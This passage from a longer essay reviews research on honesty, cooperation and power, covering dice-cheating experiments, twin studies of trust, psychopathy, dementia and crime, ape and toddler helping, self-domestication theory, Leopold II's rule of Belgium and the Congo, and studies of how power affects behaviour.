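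*Cut From the Same Cloth* reports another die-rolling test, in which students and café customers in five countries cheated a little, and almost equally in each country. Other people who predicted the results had expected the countries to differ. According to *What Deters Crime?*, the share of participants' reports that gave the better-paid side of the die ranged from 56 per cent in Portugal to 60 per cent in the United States. Honest reporting would have produced about 50 per cent.

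People's stated views on honesty are also an unreliable guide to what they have internalised. In *Social norms and dishonesty across societies*, Aycinena, Rentschler, Schulz and colleagues asked people in ten countries how wrong various kinds of dishonesty are, and measured how honestly they behaved. Those with very strict standards tended to behave less honestly.

Some studies find national differences and others do not, perhaps because they use different kinds of tasks. *Are Some Countries More Honest than Others?*, which reports a tax experiment in Sweden and Italy, notes that abstract games often show little difference between countries, while experiments about taxes or bribes show predictable differences. A student may believe that people should not lie and still think that the point of a dice game is to win money. Blocking a driveway in Manhattan was not open to that kind of reinterpretation,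 because the diplomats who did it had known since they learned to drive how people at home regard blocking driveways.

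## Twins, young children, apes and people with impaired social cognition

Diplomats from different countries differ in both ancestry and upbringing, so we cannot tell from their parking tickets how much genes matter. Twins raised together make a better comparison. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually have the same parents, home and school. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins in how they treat other people, genes are the likely reason.

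### How the twin method works

Researchers divide the variance in a trait into three shares that add up to 1. *A* is the share associated with genes (the heritability), *C* is the share due to the environment that twins have in common, and *E* is everything that makes twins differ, including errors of measurement. Identical twins have all of *A* and *C* in common, and fraternal twins have half of *A* and all of *C*. The correlations between twins should therefore be

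*r*(identical) = *A* + *C*

*r*(fraternal) = ½*A* + *C*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *A* = 2 × (*r*(identical) − *r*(fraternal)). If identical twins' choices in a game correlated at 0.30 and fraternal twins' at 0.20, then *A* would be 0.20, *C* would be 0.10 and *E* would be 0.70.

The method assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than those of fraternal twins. If parents and friends treat identical twins more similarly, and this affects how they cooperate, the calculation counts the effect as genetic.

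Several teams have studied twins using the *trust game*, in which one player may send money to a second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues, 2015) collects the results of this and other games, and adds a public goods experiment with Japanese twins. Two other teams measured trust with questionnaires. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) covers 1,012 Dutch twins and their relatives, and *Exploring the Genetic Etiology of Trust in Adolescents* (Wootton, Davis and colleagues, 2016) covers more than 7,000 British twins aged 16.

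| What the researchers measured | Share of variance associated with genes |
|---|---|
| Sending money in the trust game, United States | 10% |
| Sending money in the trust game, Sweden | 20% |
| Returning money in the trust game, United States | 17% |
| Returning money in the trust game, Sweden | 32% |
| Giving in a modified dictator game | 31% |
| Responses to offers in the ultimatum game | 42% |
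| Contributions in a public goods game, Japan | 6–13% |
| Trust in other people, Dutch questionnaire | 5% |
| Belief that other people trust you, Dutch questionnaire | 13% |
| Trust in people generally, British questionnaire | 57% |
| Trust in friends, British questionnaire | 51% |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the differences may be due to chance. *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Receptor Gene Polymorphisms* (Aspé-Sánchez, Moreno and colleagues, 2016) gives uncertainty ranges of 4 to 21 per cent for the American estimate of trust and 3 to 38 per cent for the Swedish one. The ranges overlap, so the two countries may not differ. Neither of the Dutch estimates differs significantly from zero.

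The questions differed too. The British teenagers answered yes or no to "In general I think people can be trusted", and 83 per cent said yes. The Dutch adults rated much stronger statements, such as "I dare to put my fate in the hands of most other people". They were also about 45 on average, with three more decades of good and bad experiences with people.

Differences in statistical method explain another part of the gap. The British figures are for *broad-sense* heritability, which includes the effects of particular combinations of genes that identical twins share in full but parents and children do not. Counting only the gene effects that add together, the British estimates fall to 35 per cent for trust in people generally and 14 per cent for trust in friends. The Dutch team used data on parents, spouses and children to separate the effects of genes from attitudes that parents pass on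 by example. According to Wootton and colleagues, the Dutch estimates would have been 16 and 17 per cent without that separation.

Games tend to give low heritability estimates because a single decision is a noisy measure, and all the noise counts towards *E*. Suppose half of the variance in one trust-game decision comes from passing moods and guesses. A heritability of 20 per cent would then mean that genes account for 40 per cent of the lasting differences between people. Noise has much less effect on the lower Dutch estimate of 5 per cent. When a separate group answered the questions about trust in others twice, two months apart, their scores correlated at 0.76, so correcting for noise would raise the estimate only to about 7 per cent.

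Van Lange and colleagues think trust is unusual because it depends on how other people have behaved. The trust-game results fit this idea, since in both countries genes accounted for more of the variance in returning money than in sending it. Sending money depends partly on whether you expect a stranger to be honest, while returning it depends more on your own honesty.

Lewontin's warning that heritability depends on the environment also applies within a single game. The Japanese twins stated what they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Hiraishi and colleagues estimated a heritability of 8 per cent when the others gave very little and 13 per cent when the others gave a lot. People differ more when the others give a lot, because free riders keep everything while conditional cooperators match the group. But with only 98 identical and 29 fraternal pairs, the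 estimates are too imprecise to show that heritability differed between the two cases.

Wootton and colleagues also estimated heritability directly from DNA, by checking whether unrelated people with more similar genes were more similar in trust. Their estimates were 7 per cent for general trust and 6 per cent for trust in friends, but the standard errors were 17 and 24 percentage points, so the true figures could be zero or above 40 per cent. They found no effect of genetic variants linked to the receptor for oxytocin, a hormone that earlier studies had connected with trust.

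In these studies, genes account for either some of the differences or too little to detect, and in most of them well over half of the variance is due to other causes. The shared environment tends to matter little, accounting for between 2 and 12 per cent of the variance in the trust-game studies. The twins in each study grew up under the same courts, schools and national customs, so these explain none of the differences among them. The low figures are therefore compatible with the evidence that people learn norms where they grow up.

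### Whether some people are reliably cooperative

Genes and upbringing could both produce people who are cooperative across situations. Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, looked for such people among more than 7,000 participants in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. The Norwegians came from a panel recruited at random from the national population register, a much broader sample than the usual groups of students.

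People who gave more in the dictator game also tended to contribute more in the public goods game. The correlation was 0.31 in the United States, 0.22 in Norway, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden. These correlations are modest. At 0.22, behaviour in one game accounts for about 5 per cent of the variance in the other.

The researchers then compared decisions at two times, about four months apart in Norway. They gave each person a stability score of 1 minus the difference between their average cooperation at the two times, on a scale from 0 to 1. They classed the 70.8 per cent of people who scored above 0.67 as highly stable, but about 55 per cent would score that high if people chose at random each time, with every level of cooperation equally likely.

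Their comparison of types is more informative. Norwegians who had given nothing in both of the first games cooperated at a rate of about 30 per cent in later games, while those who had given everything cooperated at about 60 per cent. In the United States, the rate for those who had given nothing was 21 per cent. People who started at opposite extremes therefore still differed clearly months later, but by much less. In most comparisons, people who cooperated more were no more willing to punish, so a group's generous members and its enforcers may be different people.

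The Norwegians were individually more consistent than the Hadza, who showed almost no such consistency from year to year. The two results are compatible, because the Hadza had moved to new camps with new neighbours, whereas most of the Norwegians probably had the same neighbours and jobs, and they played anonymously online both times. These stable surroundings may partly explain their consistent behaviour. Reigstad and colleagues note that the games cannot show whether the consistency is genetic or environmental.

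### Psychopathy

Twin studies and repeated games measure differences between people, so they miss traits that nearly everyone shares. Researchers can learn what such a trait does by studying people who have less of it.

*Psychopathy* is a personality disorder whose main features are manipulativeness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and remorse. Questionnaires measure milder versions of these traits in the general population. *Primary* psychopathy refers to callousness and manipulation, and *secondary* psychopathy to impulsive and self-destructive behaviour.

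Ibáñez, Sabater-Grande and colleagues (2016), in *Take the Money and Run*, had 220 Spanish students play a simple trust game in pairs. The first player could end the game with €10 each or trust the second player, who then chose between €20 each and a split of €30 for themselves and €5 for the first player. Of the 110 first players, 52 trusted their partner. Of those partners, 33 chose €20 each and 19 took the €30.

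Second players who took the €30 scored higher on both kinds of psychopathy, but among first players psychopathy was unrelated to the decision to trust. This makes sense if psychopathic traits weaken concern for others more than the pursuit of gain, since the first player can gain money by trusting, while the second player only loses money by being fair.

The 52 participants were a small sample of ordinary students. Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates*, found a similar pattern in two prisons in Chania, Greece, where 105 inmates played a trust game and other games. Inmates who betrayed a partner's trust had higher primary psychopathy scores. Those who refused to cooperate in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a two-player game in which each player earns more by not cooperating whatever the other does, scored higher on both scales.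 *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* cites a meta-analysis in which psychopathy was among the personality traits most strongly associated with less prosocial behaviour.

According to Balafoutas and colleagues, some studies found prisoners in general less generous or cooperative than other people, some found hardly any difference, and some found them more generous or cooperative. Having broken the law is therefore a poor predictor of how someone plays these games, even though violent crime is concentrated among a few people and psychopathic offenders commit more of it than other offenders do.

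High scorers on psychopathy live under the same laws as everyone else and usually know the same norms, so their behaviour is evidence that these norms rely on feelings that most people have. But neither trust game allowed punishment, so nothing except conscience protected the first player, and we can't tell from the results how well such people respond to sanctions. The games also do not prove that the missing feelings are innate. Some researchers believe that people are born with primary psychopathy and that the environment causes the secondary kind, but this is still disputed.

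### When dementia damages social behaviour

In dementia, part of a person's brain degenerates while they go on living in the same country, and often in the same marriage. This allows a comparison that twins and games cannot provide. In *behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia*, the frontal and temporal lobes degenerate, and changes in personality and conduct are often the first sign.

*Criminal minds in dementia* (Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo, 2025) combined 14 studies of people with dementia and related diseases. More than 50 per cent of patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia had shown what the researchers call criminal risk behaviour, compared with about 10 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease. Most of the patients with frontotemporal dementia who showed such behaviour were offending for the first time.

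The definition behind the 50 per cent figure includes traffic violations and urinating in public as well as theft and violence, and most of the offences were minor. The studies also covered different periods, in some cases the whole illness, so the percentages cannot be compared with annual crime rates.

In a Swedish study, *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* (2019), Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues read the medical records of 220 patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed after death. They left out physical aggression, which they had covered in an earlier study.

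| Behaviour the researchers classed as criminal | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 42.0% | 14.9% |
| Traffic violations | 18.5% | 2.0% |
| Theft | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Sexual advances | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| Contact with police because of criminal behaviour | 15.1% | 2.0% |

Alzheimer's patients are also ill and confused but offended much less, so general mental decline cannot be the whole explanation. The location of the damage seems to matter even among patients with frontotemporal dementia. Of those whose brains had deposits of the protein tau, 14 per cent had offended, compared with 59 per cent of the others. Liljegren and colleagues suggest that many patients in the tau group had damage centred on the brainstem and other structures near the midline, while the others had more damage to the cortex, where the researchers locate empathy and the control of behaviour.

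Several patients with frontotemporal dementia could say, when asked, that what they were doing was wrong, but they carried on and made excuses. They had lost either the wish to follow the norm or the ability to stop themselves. An internalised norm therefore seems to require more than knowing a rule, and a lifetime under good institutions cannot preserve it once the necessary parts of the brain fail.

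The records may be biased, because the researchers knew each patient's diagnosis as they read, and doctors who suspected frontotemporal dementia may have asked more questions about bad behaviour. Police registers in Finland, which avoid part of this problem, show that people with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's disease committed more crimes than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis their crime rates fell by up to half, and were no higher than the general population's. Schroeter and colleagues do not identify the cause of the fall. Growing disability probably contributed, and relatives may also have helped by taking over the patients' car keys and bank accounts. If supervision did help, other people were partly making up for the self-control that the patients had lost.

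### Toddlers and chimpanzees

Very young children have had little time to learn norms, and chimpanzees have no courts, schools or religions. The psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello therefore studied both to find out how helpful they are without much teaching.

*Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* describes an experiment in which 18-month-old children watched an adult drop things out of reach or struggle with an obstacle. Most helped at least once, without praise or reward. In later work, children helped at 14 months, and rewarding toddlers made them less helpful afterwards, which suggests they had not been helping for a reward. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* reports that infants also help without being asked in Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Peru, though at somewhat different rates.

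Chimpanzees also help others. Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007), in *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, tested chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. *With a Little Help from a Friend* describes how each chimpanzee saw a person it barely knew reach through the bars for a stick that was too far away. The chimpanzees handed over the stick about as often as 18-month-old children did in a similar test, whether or not they were rewarded. They still helped when it took more effort, and in another experiment they helped unrelated chimpanzees get food. A willingness to help may therefore be older than the human species.

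The species differ more clearly in how they share food. In *Differences in the Social Motivations and Emotions of Humans*, Tomasello describes an experiment in which pairs of children or chimpanzees worked together for food, and one partner ended up with most of it. Children with the larger share gave away just enough to make the shares equal, but chimpanzees did not. In *Does tolerance allow bonobos to outperform chimpanzees on a cooperative task?*, only 4 of 53 chimpanzee pairs shared food after cooperating when one partner could keep it all.

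Wild chimpanzees share monkey meat after a group hunt, but mainly with allies or with those who beg and harass them. This resembles demand sharing among some human foragers. The children in the experiments, by contrast, shared without pressure.

Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023), in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, confirmed that chimpanzees and bonobos do not start exchanging food of their own accord, but found that they would return food to a partner they believed had given them some on purpose. Only 12 apes took part in the main test.

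Some of the contrast may also come from how researchers test each species. In one common task, a subject chooses between getting food alone and getting food for both itself and a partner. Chimpanzees choose at random, while children supposedly prefer to feed both. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* points out that 18-month-olds also chose at random, and that two-year-olds chose generously only when the adult said she wanted the food. The two-year-olds may have been doing what the adult asked.

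Children and chimpanzees also differ in both brain and upbringing. San parents encourage sharing from infancy, and a toddler in Germany or Canada has spent more than a year with adults who feed, comfort and praise her. The experiments are therefore good evidence that children readily come to share under ordinary care, but weaker evidence that they would do so under any care.

### Whether babies prefer helpers

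Studies of babies in their first year seemed to avoid this problem. In the best-known experiment, a baby watches a puppet show in which one character tries to climb a hill, another pushes it up and a third pushes it down. The baby then reaches for one of the two that pushed. Early studies found that most babies chose the helper, which suggested that people begin to judge others before anyone can teach them how.

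Many laboratories then repeated the experiment together. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports evidence against the preference in the hill experiment and concludes that the effect is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or does not exist.

The question is open for other ways of testing babies. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that 11-month-olds looked longer at a helper than at a hinderer in a scene with a ball. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, and the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill. But babies of that age have had months of social experience, and preferring a helpful puppet is different from being helpful. The toddlers who picked up dropped objects are better evidence of an early disposition to cooperate.

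### Killing the bullies

If human brains are unusually well suited to cooperation, the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's account of how aggression evolved may help explain why. He distinguishes *reactive aggression*, a hot-tempered response to a threat or provocation, such as a punch thrown in a bar, from *proactive aggression*, a planned attack in pursuit of a goal, such as an ambush. *Honor in the Wild* summarises his view that human evolution reduced reactive aggression and increased our capacity for proactive aggression, because self-control helps people both to keep their tempers and to carry out plans.

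Wrangham compares the first change to the taming of animals. Domesticated mammals are less reactive than their wild relatives and often have smaller teeth and shorter faces. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* (Kimbrough, Myers and Robson, 2021) lists similar changes in human fossils, including smaller bodies and less difference between the sexes. Since nobody bred humans, Wrangham and others call the process *self-domestication*. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) dates it to roughly the last 300,000 years.

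He thinks the breeders were coalitions of ordinary men. In his account, which builds on Boehm's claim that foragers killed bullies, a violent man could dominate a group as long as each of the others was afraid to face him alone. Once language let the others share complaints and plan an attack, they could kill him at little risk to themselves. Violent-tempered men then left fewer descendants, and over thousands of generations people became calmer and more anxious about what the group thought of them.

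Chimpanzees pose a difficulty for this theory because they also sometimes gang up and kill a member of their own group, yet they remain highly reactive. In *Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness*, Wrangham accepts that the ability to kill a dominant male cannot by itself explain the change in humans. He argues that humans were set apart by their ability to conspire, agreeing on a target in advance and choosing when to attack.

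The fossils may show that people became tamer, but not who did the selecting. Wrangham reviews nine possible explanations, including one in which women preferred gentler men. Kimbrough and colleagues propose another, infanticide. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Wrangham's admission that it is impossible to quantify how often early humans executed one another. He relies partly on indirect evidence, such as the fact that mobile foragers lack the domineering alpha males found in other primates.

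### Genes that adapted to culture

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson give culture a larger role. In their theory of *gene-culture coevolution*, customs change which genes spread. Dairy farming, for example, favored people whose genes let them digest milk as adults.

Cooperation could have evolved in a similar way. People copy successful neighbours and conform to the majority, so groups develop different norms. Groups whose norms support cooperation tend to grow and to displace or influence others. Within a group, people who break the norms lose allies, mates or sometimes their lives. Those who learn norms quickly and feel bound by them avoid these losses, so genes that promote these traits spread. People whose brains have evolved this way can maintain more demanding norms, and the process continues.

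The essay *AI, Pinocchio, and the Evolution of Conscience* (2026) argues that Wrangham's and Boyd's theories differ mainly in how central violence was. Boyd gives more weight to imitation and to how external rules become commitments people care about, though his account also includes punishment, which is sometimes violent.

The theories explain somewhat different things, and both could be partly right. Executions could explain why people everywhere have calmer tempers. An evolved readiness to absorb local norms would help explain why students in Boston and Athens, with much the same brains, punished such different people. Neither theory has direct evidence of how people lived together hundreds of thousands of years ago.

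In both accounts, sanctions shaped the brain. The threat of exclusion or death favoured people who kept their tempers and cared about their reputations, and their descendants now feel shame even when no one threatens them. The brain also made sanctions possible, because no group could enforce a norm until its members could gossip, plan and agree on who had broken it. Evidence that a cooperative instinct is innate is therefore not evidence against the importance of institutions, since early institutions may have helped produce that instinct.

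A disposition that evolved under sanctions may not need them to work today. Many students reported their dice rolls honestly when nobody could have caught them lying, and patients with frontotemporal dementia stole even though the law still applied to them. But Wrangham's theory also implies that people are disposed to kill in coordinated groups, because it holds that the men who survived and had children were those who could stay calm, agree on a victim and kill him together.

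## Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo, and what power does to people

In Wrangham's account, early humans grew calmer because coalitions killed the men who tried to dominate them. Some later rulers, including Leopold II, had little to fear from the people they ruled. Leopold was king of Belgium from 1865 until his death in 1909, and shared power there with an elected parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a vast territory in central Africa, where he held sole power.

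*Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) calls Leopold's rule a nearly perfect natural experiment, because he ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time under very different institutions.

### One king and two governments

When Leopold came to the throne, only 137,000 of Belgium's nearly six million people could vote, but the country was still unusually democratic for its time. Leopold used his powers to the full, twice removing cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he still depended on an elected government and complained openly that the constitution restricted him.

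Belgium industrialised quickly during Leopold's reign. Workers gained the right to strike in 1873. In 1886 he strongly supported a huge programme of road and railway building to reduce unemployment, and three years later he supported a law that barred children under 12 from working and limited older children to twelve hours a day.

Leopold never visited the Congo. He ruled it through a private army, the Force Publique, whose members received low wages and large commissions for delivering rubber. They forced villagers to collect it, and beat, maimed or killed those who missed their quotas. Officers also rewarded soldiers for killing rebels and accepted severed hands as proof, so soldiers cut hands from people who had not rebelled, including children. One soldier told a Danish missionary that the commissioner had promised them a shorter term of service if they brought in plenty of hands. Leopold's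 government built roads only where they helped move rubber.

Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed. Nobody knows the number, because nobody had counted the population when Leopold took over. Historians start from rough counts made in the 1920s, when about ten million people lived in the Congo, and estimate how far the population had fallen. The loss was ten million if the population had halved, but just over one million if it had fallen by a tenth. Published estimates range from about one million to about fifteen million. Besides killings, they include people who died of hunger or sleeping sickness, people who fled, and children who were never born. Forced labour made all of these losses worse, but no one can say by how much. The contrast with Belgium is enormous even on the lowest estimate.

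### Accountability or contempt

Bueno de Mesquita attributes the contrast to how many supporters a ruler needs. He calls the people with some say in choosing the leader the *selectorate*, and those whose support the leader needs to stay in office the *winning coalition*. A ruler can buy the loyalty of a small winning coalition with private rewards, but cannot afford to do this for a large one and does better by providing things that benefit everyone.

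Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler has 100 million francs to spend. If he needs ten backers, he can give each of them a million and keep 90 million. If he needs a million backers, dividing the whole budget among them would give each only 100 francs. He would win more support by spending the 100 million on a railway worth 300 francs to each of them. A selfish ruler would therefore build the railway if he needed a million backers, but not if he needed ten.

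The rival explanation is that Leopold cared about Belgians and did not think Congolese people deserved concern. Both explanations fit the basic facts, because Belgium and the Congo differed both in his accountability to the people and in his concern for them, but they make different predictions about other rulers. If accountability explains the difference, a ruler with a small coalition should also exploit people of his own nation and race, whereas if concern explains it, he should treat them well even when they cannot remove him.

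Bueno de Mesquita tests whether racism explains Leopold's rule in the Congo by comparing him with Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese man who seized power in the same territory in 1965 and ruled it for 32 years. Mobutu abolished competitive elections and stole foreign aid on a huge scale, and Bueno de Mesquita holds him responsible for hundreds of thousands of murders. Racism is therefore not necessary for this kind of rule. But the comparison doesn't show that racism made no difference to Leopold, who was responsible for far more deaths even by Bueno de Mesquita's figures. A ruler can also share a race with poor villagers without caring about them.

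Leopold's loss of the Congo suggests that accountability and concern for others work together. The campaigner Edmund Morel noticed that ships brought riches from the Congo to Belgium and carried back almost nothing but weapons, and concluded that the riches came from slave labour. Foreign opinion and the Belgian parliament eventually forced Leopold to hand the territory to the Belgian state, which ruled it badly but much less brutally. Congolese people had no vote in Belgium before or after the transfer. Accountability helped them only because some people who could pressure Leopold cared what happened to them, and for two decades too few knew or cared enough.

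Ministers and parliament made Belgium's laws, so good government there may be poor evidence of how Leopold himself behaved. Bueno de Mesquita reports that energy use grew faster during his reign, but this kind of statistical test cannot separate the king's influence from the industrial revolution's.

Bueno de Mesquita asks which Leopold was the real one and concludes that the ruler of the Congo comes closer, because there he was free to choose. In terms of a behaviour function, both were equally real, but his rule of the Congo better shows what he would do when nobody could stop him. The case also counts against the idea that years in power had made him cruel to everyone, since he supported child labour laws in Belgium while his soldiers terrorised children in the Congo.

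### Brazilian mayors who cannot run again

A cleaner comparison would involve many rulers, all governing their own people, who differ mainly in whether voters can punish them. Ferraz and Finan (2011) make such a comparison in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, using Brazilian mayors, who may serve only two terms in a row. First-term mayors who steal risk losing the next election, but second-term mayors can't run in it, and few return to office later.

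In 2003 the Brazilian government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money since 2001. A team spent about a week in each place, checking accounts, inspecting building works and talking to residents. In Itapetinga they found that the municipality had advertised school lunch contracts one hour before the deadline, and that only a firm owned by the mayor's brother had replied in time.

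Ferraz and Finan read the reports on 476 municipalities and calculated the share of audited money that involved corruption. The share was 5.5 per cent under 270 first-term mayors and 7.4 per cent under 206 second-term mayors. They estimated that the chance of re-election was associated with 27 per cent less corruption. After they adjusted for the characteristics of mayors and municipalities, the gap grew from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

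The lottery decided which towns the auditors visited, but not which mayors were in their second term, and towns that re-elect their mayors may differ from those that don't. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won re-election in 2000 with towns where the mayor had barely lost to a newcomer. Such close results are largely luck, so the two groups of towns should be similar. The estimated gap was between 2.8 and 4.7 points, depending on the statistical model, though the least precise estimate could not be distinguished from zero.

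Looking only at close elections makes the towns similar, but the mayors still differ. Second-term mayors have won twice, and the skill that helped them win might also help them steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win the next election, and the gap remained. It also remained when they compared second-term mayors with newcomers who had as much political experience. They could not completely rule out that mayors learn to steal over time, but learning alone would not easily explain why the gap almost disappeared in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, and reached 9 points in towns without local media. No longer facing reelection seems to matter less where journalists or prosecutors are watching.

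The difference is modest compared with that between Leopold's rule in Belgium and in the Congo. More than nine-tenths of the audited money showed no sign of corruption, even under second-term mayors. But these mayors had lost only one restraint and were still subject to courts, police and a national government.

### Change, revelation and attraction

Powerful people might behave worse than others for at least three reasons. Power may change people, for instance by making them less attentive to those below them. It may reveal what they were always like, by removing the penalties that held them back. Or it may attract people who were already selfish, in which case many rulers would be bad even if ruling had no effect on them.

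The Brazilian comparison mostly supports the second explanation. First-term and second-term mayors had all sought the same job, so attraction to power cannot easily explain the difference between them.

An experimenter can rule out attraction to power as an explanation for its abuse by assigning power at random. It is harder to tell whether power changes people or reveals what they were already like. If it reveals them, traits measured beforehand should predict who will abuse it. If it changes them, they should begin to think or feel differently, and the effect might grow the longer they hold power.

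The best-known psychological theory of power is about how power changes people. In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) define power as a person's relative capacity to alter others' states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. They distinguish it from status, the respect that others grant. Powerful people have many rewards within reach and few people to fear. According to the theory, they therefore pay more attention to rewards, feel more positive emotions, think more automatically and act with less inhibition, while people with little power attend to threats and hold back.

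The theory does not imply that power makes people bad, since a less inhibited person may be quicker to rescue a stranger as well as to grab money.

### Giving students power over other people's money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave Swiss business students power over each other's earnings in a version of the dictator game. In the first of two experiments, they appointed 162 leaders at random. By default, a leader with one follower earned 220 points and the follower earned 190. The leader could instead choose a more equal option or a selfish one, which raised the leader's earnings by 50 points and lowered the follower's by 60. Some leaders had three followers, and some had an extra option that raised their own earnings by 150 points and lowered the followers' by 180 in total.

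| Estimated chance that a leader chose a selfish option | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra option | 39% | 61% |
| With the extra option | 59% | 78% |

Leaders with more power were clearly more selfish, although their followers were sitting in the same room.

In the second experiment, the students first said what a responsible leader ought to do. Only about 3 per cent named the selfish option. The experimenters announced this result and then appointed 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. The experimenters gave 72 of them, chosen at random, two more followers in the second stage and let them choose the very selfish option in the third.

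Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47 per cent of those with less power never chose a selfish option in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with more power. The estimated chance that a leader with growing power would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent in the first stage to 25 per cent in the second and 39 per cent in the third. For the other leaders, it stayed at about 14 per cent.

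Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts. Their experiment shows that people behave worse when they have more tempting options, but it is weak evidence that holding power gradually changes their character. Because the researchers held the followers' total loss constant, a leader who chose the ordinary selfish option took only 20 points from each of three followers, compared with 60 from a single follower. Some leaders may have felt that the harm was smaller. The extra option also offered three times as much money for being selfish. Leaders whose power did not grow still had complete control over their follower's pay, yet they did not become greedier over 15 rounds.

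A later experiment offers more direct evidence of change. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) varied the same two kinds of power in *Does power corrupt the mind?* and found that leaders with more followers relied less on principles when reasoning about moral problems.

### Whether good people use power well

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, proposed that the effect of power depends on *moral identity*, which is how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. They expected feeling powerful to make people with a weak moral identity more self-interested and people with a strong one less so. A survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment supported the idea that power brings out existing differences between people.

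Bendahan and colleagues found that students who scored higher on a personality test of honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, but greater power then affected them about as much as it affected anyone else. The researchers had also measured testosterone in the students' saliva weeks earlier. Power increased selfishness more in leaders with high testosterone than in those with low testosterone, though this result comes from one sample of 168 students.

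The two studies may disagree because they measured different traits. Someone can be careful not to lie without seeing morality as central to who they are. If power amplifies moral identity, choosing leaders carefully could be enough. But even well-chosen leaders need checks if greater power tempts honest and dishonest people alike.

### Replications and recent reviews

Many studies of power asked people to remember a time when they had it, showed them words related to it, or had them stand in a confident posture, without giving them any actual power. Several well-known results from this research have failed to replicate.

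In a 2006 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues, people who had just recalled having power were more likely to draw a letter E on their foreheads so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to others. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at taking another person's perspective. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2016 attempt that found no evidence of this effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk also repeated the experiment in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (2017), and their combined estimate was compatible with an effect in either direction.

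Other replications also failed to support the theory that power disinhibits people. FORRT's *Differentiating Social and Personal Power* lists a 2019 attempt that did not reproduce the expected increase in approach behaviour. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a 2015 experiment in which people who held "power poses" said they felt more powerful but took no more risks and showed no hormonal changes. Some of the usual techniques for making people feel powerful may not work. They failed in two of the three studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*

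The largest review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey and colleagues, 2025), is more favourable to Keltner's theory. It combined 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants. People with more power paid more attention to rewards, felt better and acted more boldly, and emotion accounted for most of the link between power and behaviour. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), lead author Tyler Sabey compares power to caffeine, which enhances what is already there. The review links power to helping and speaking up, but also to aggression and sexual harassment.

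Causation may be reversed in some of these associations, because cheerful and bold people are more likely to gain power or to feel that they have it. In a Chinese review of 154 papers, *权力接近−抑制行为理论* (the approach-inhibition theory of power and behaviour), Wei and Jiao (2025) found that the feeling of power explained behaviour better than actual power did. Actual power made people bolder by making them feel powerful, but it also separately made them more cautious, perhaps because people with real positions have more to lose.

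None of this settles whether power makes people less cooperative. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *状态权力感对亲社会行为的影响* (the effect of a temporary sense of power on prosocial behaviour), combined 106 results from experiments with 14,871 people. The average effect was a decrease of 0.08 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The average concealed a sharp contrast, however:

| Could others see the behaviour? | Number of results | Effect of power on prosocial behaviour (standard deviations) | 95% range |
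|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 10 | +0.75 | +0.32 to +1.17 |
| No | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to +0.02 |
| Not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to +0.06 |

In experiments, a sense of power made people more generous in public and possibly less generous in private. Power also increased prosocial behaviour when an appeal stressed what the helper would gain, but not when it stressed the benefit to others. If these results hold up, powerful people still care about their reputations, and a ruler whose acts are visible may behave well for that reason. But the results come from only a few experiments, most of which studied feelings of power that lasted minutes.

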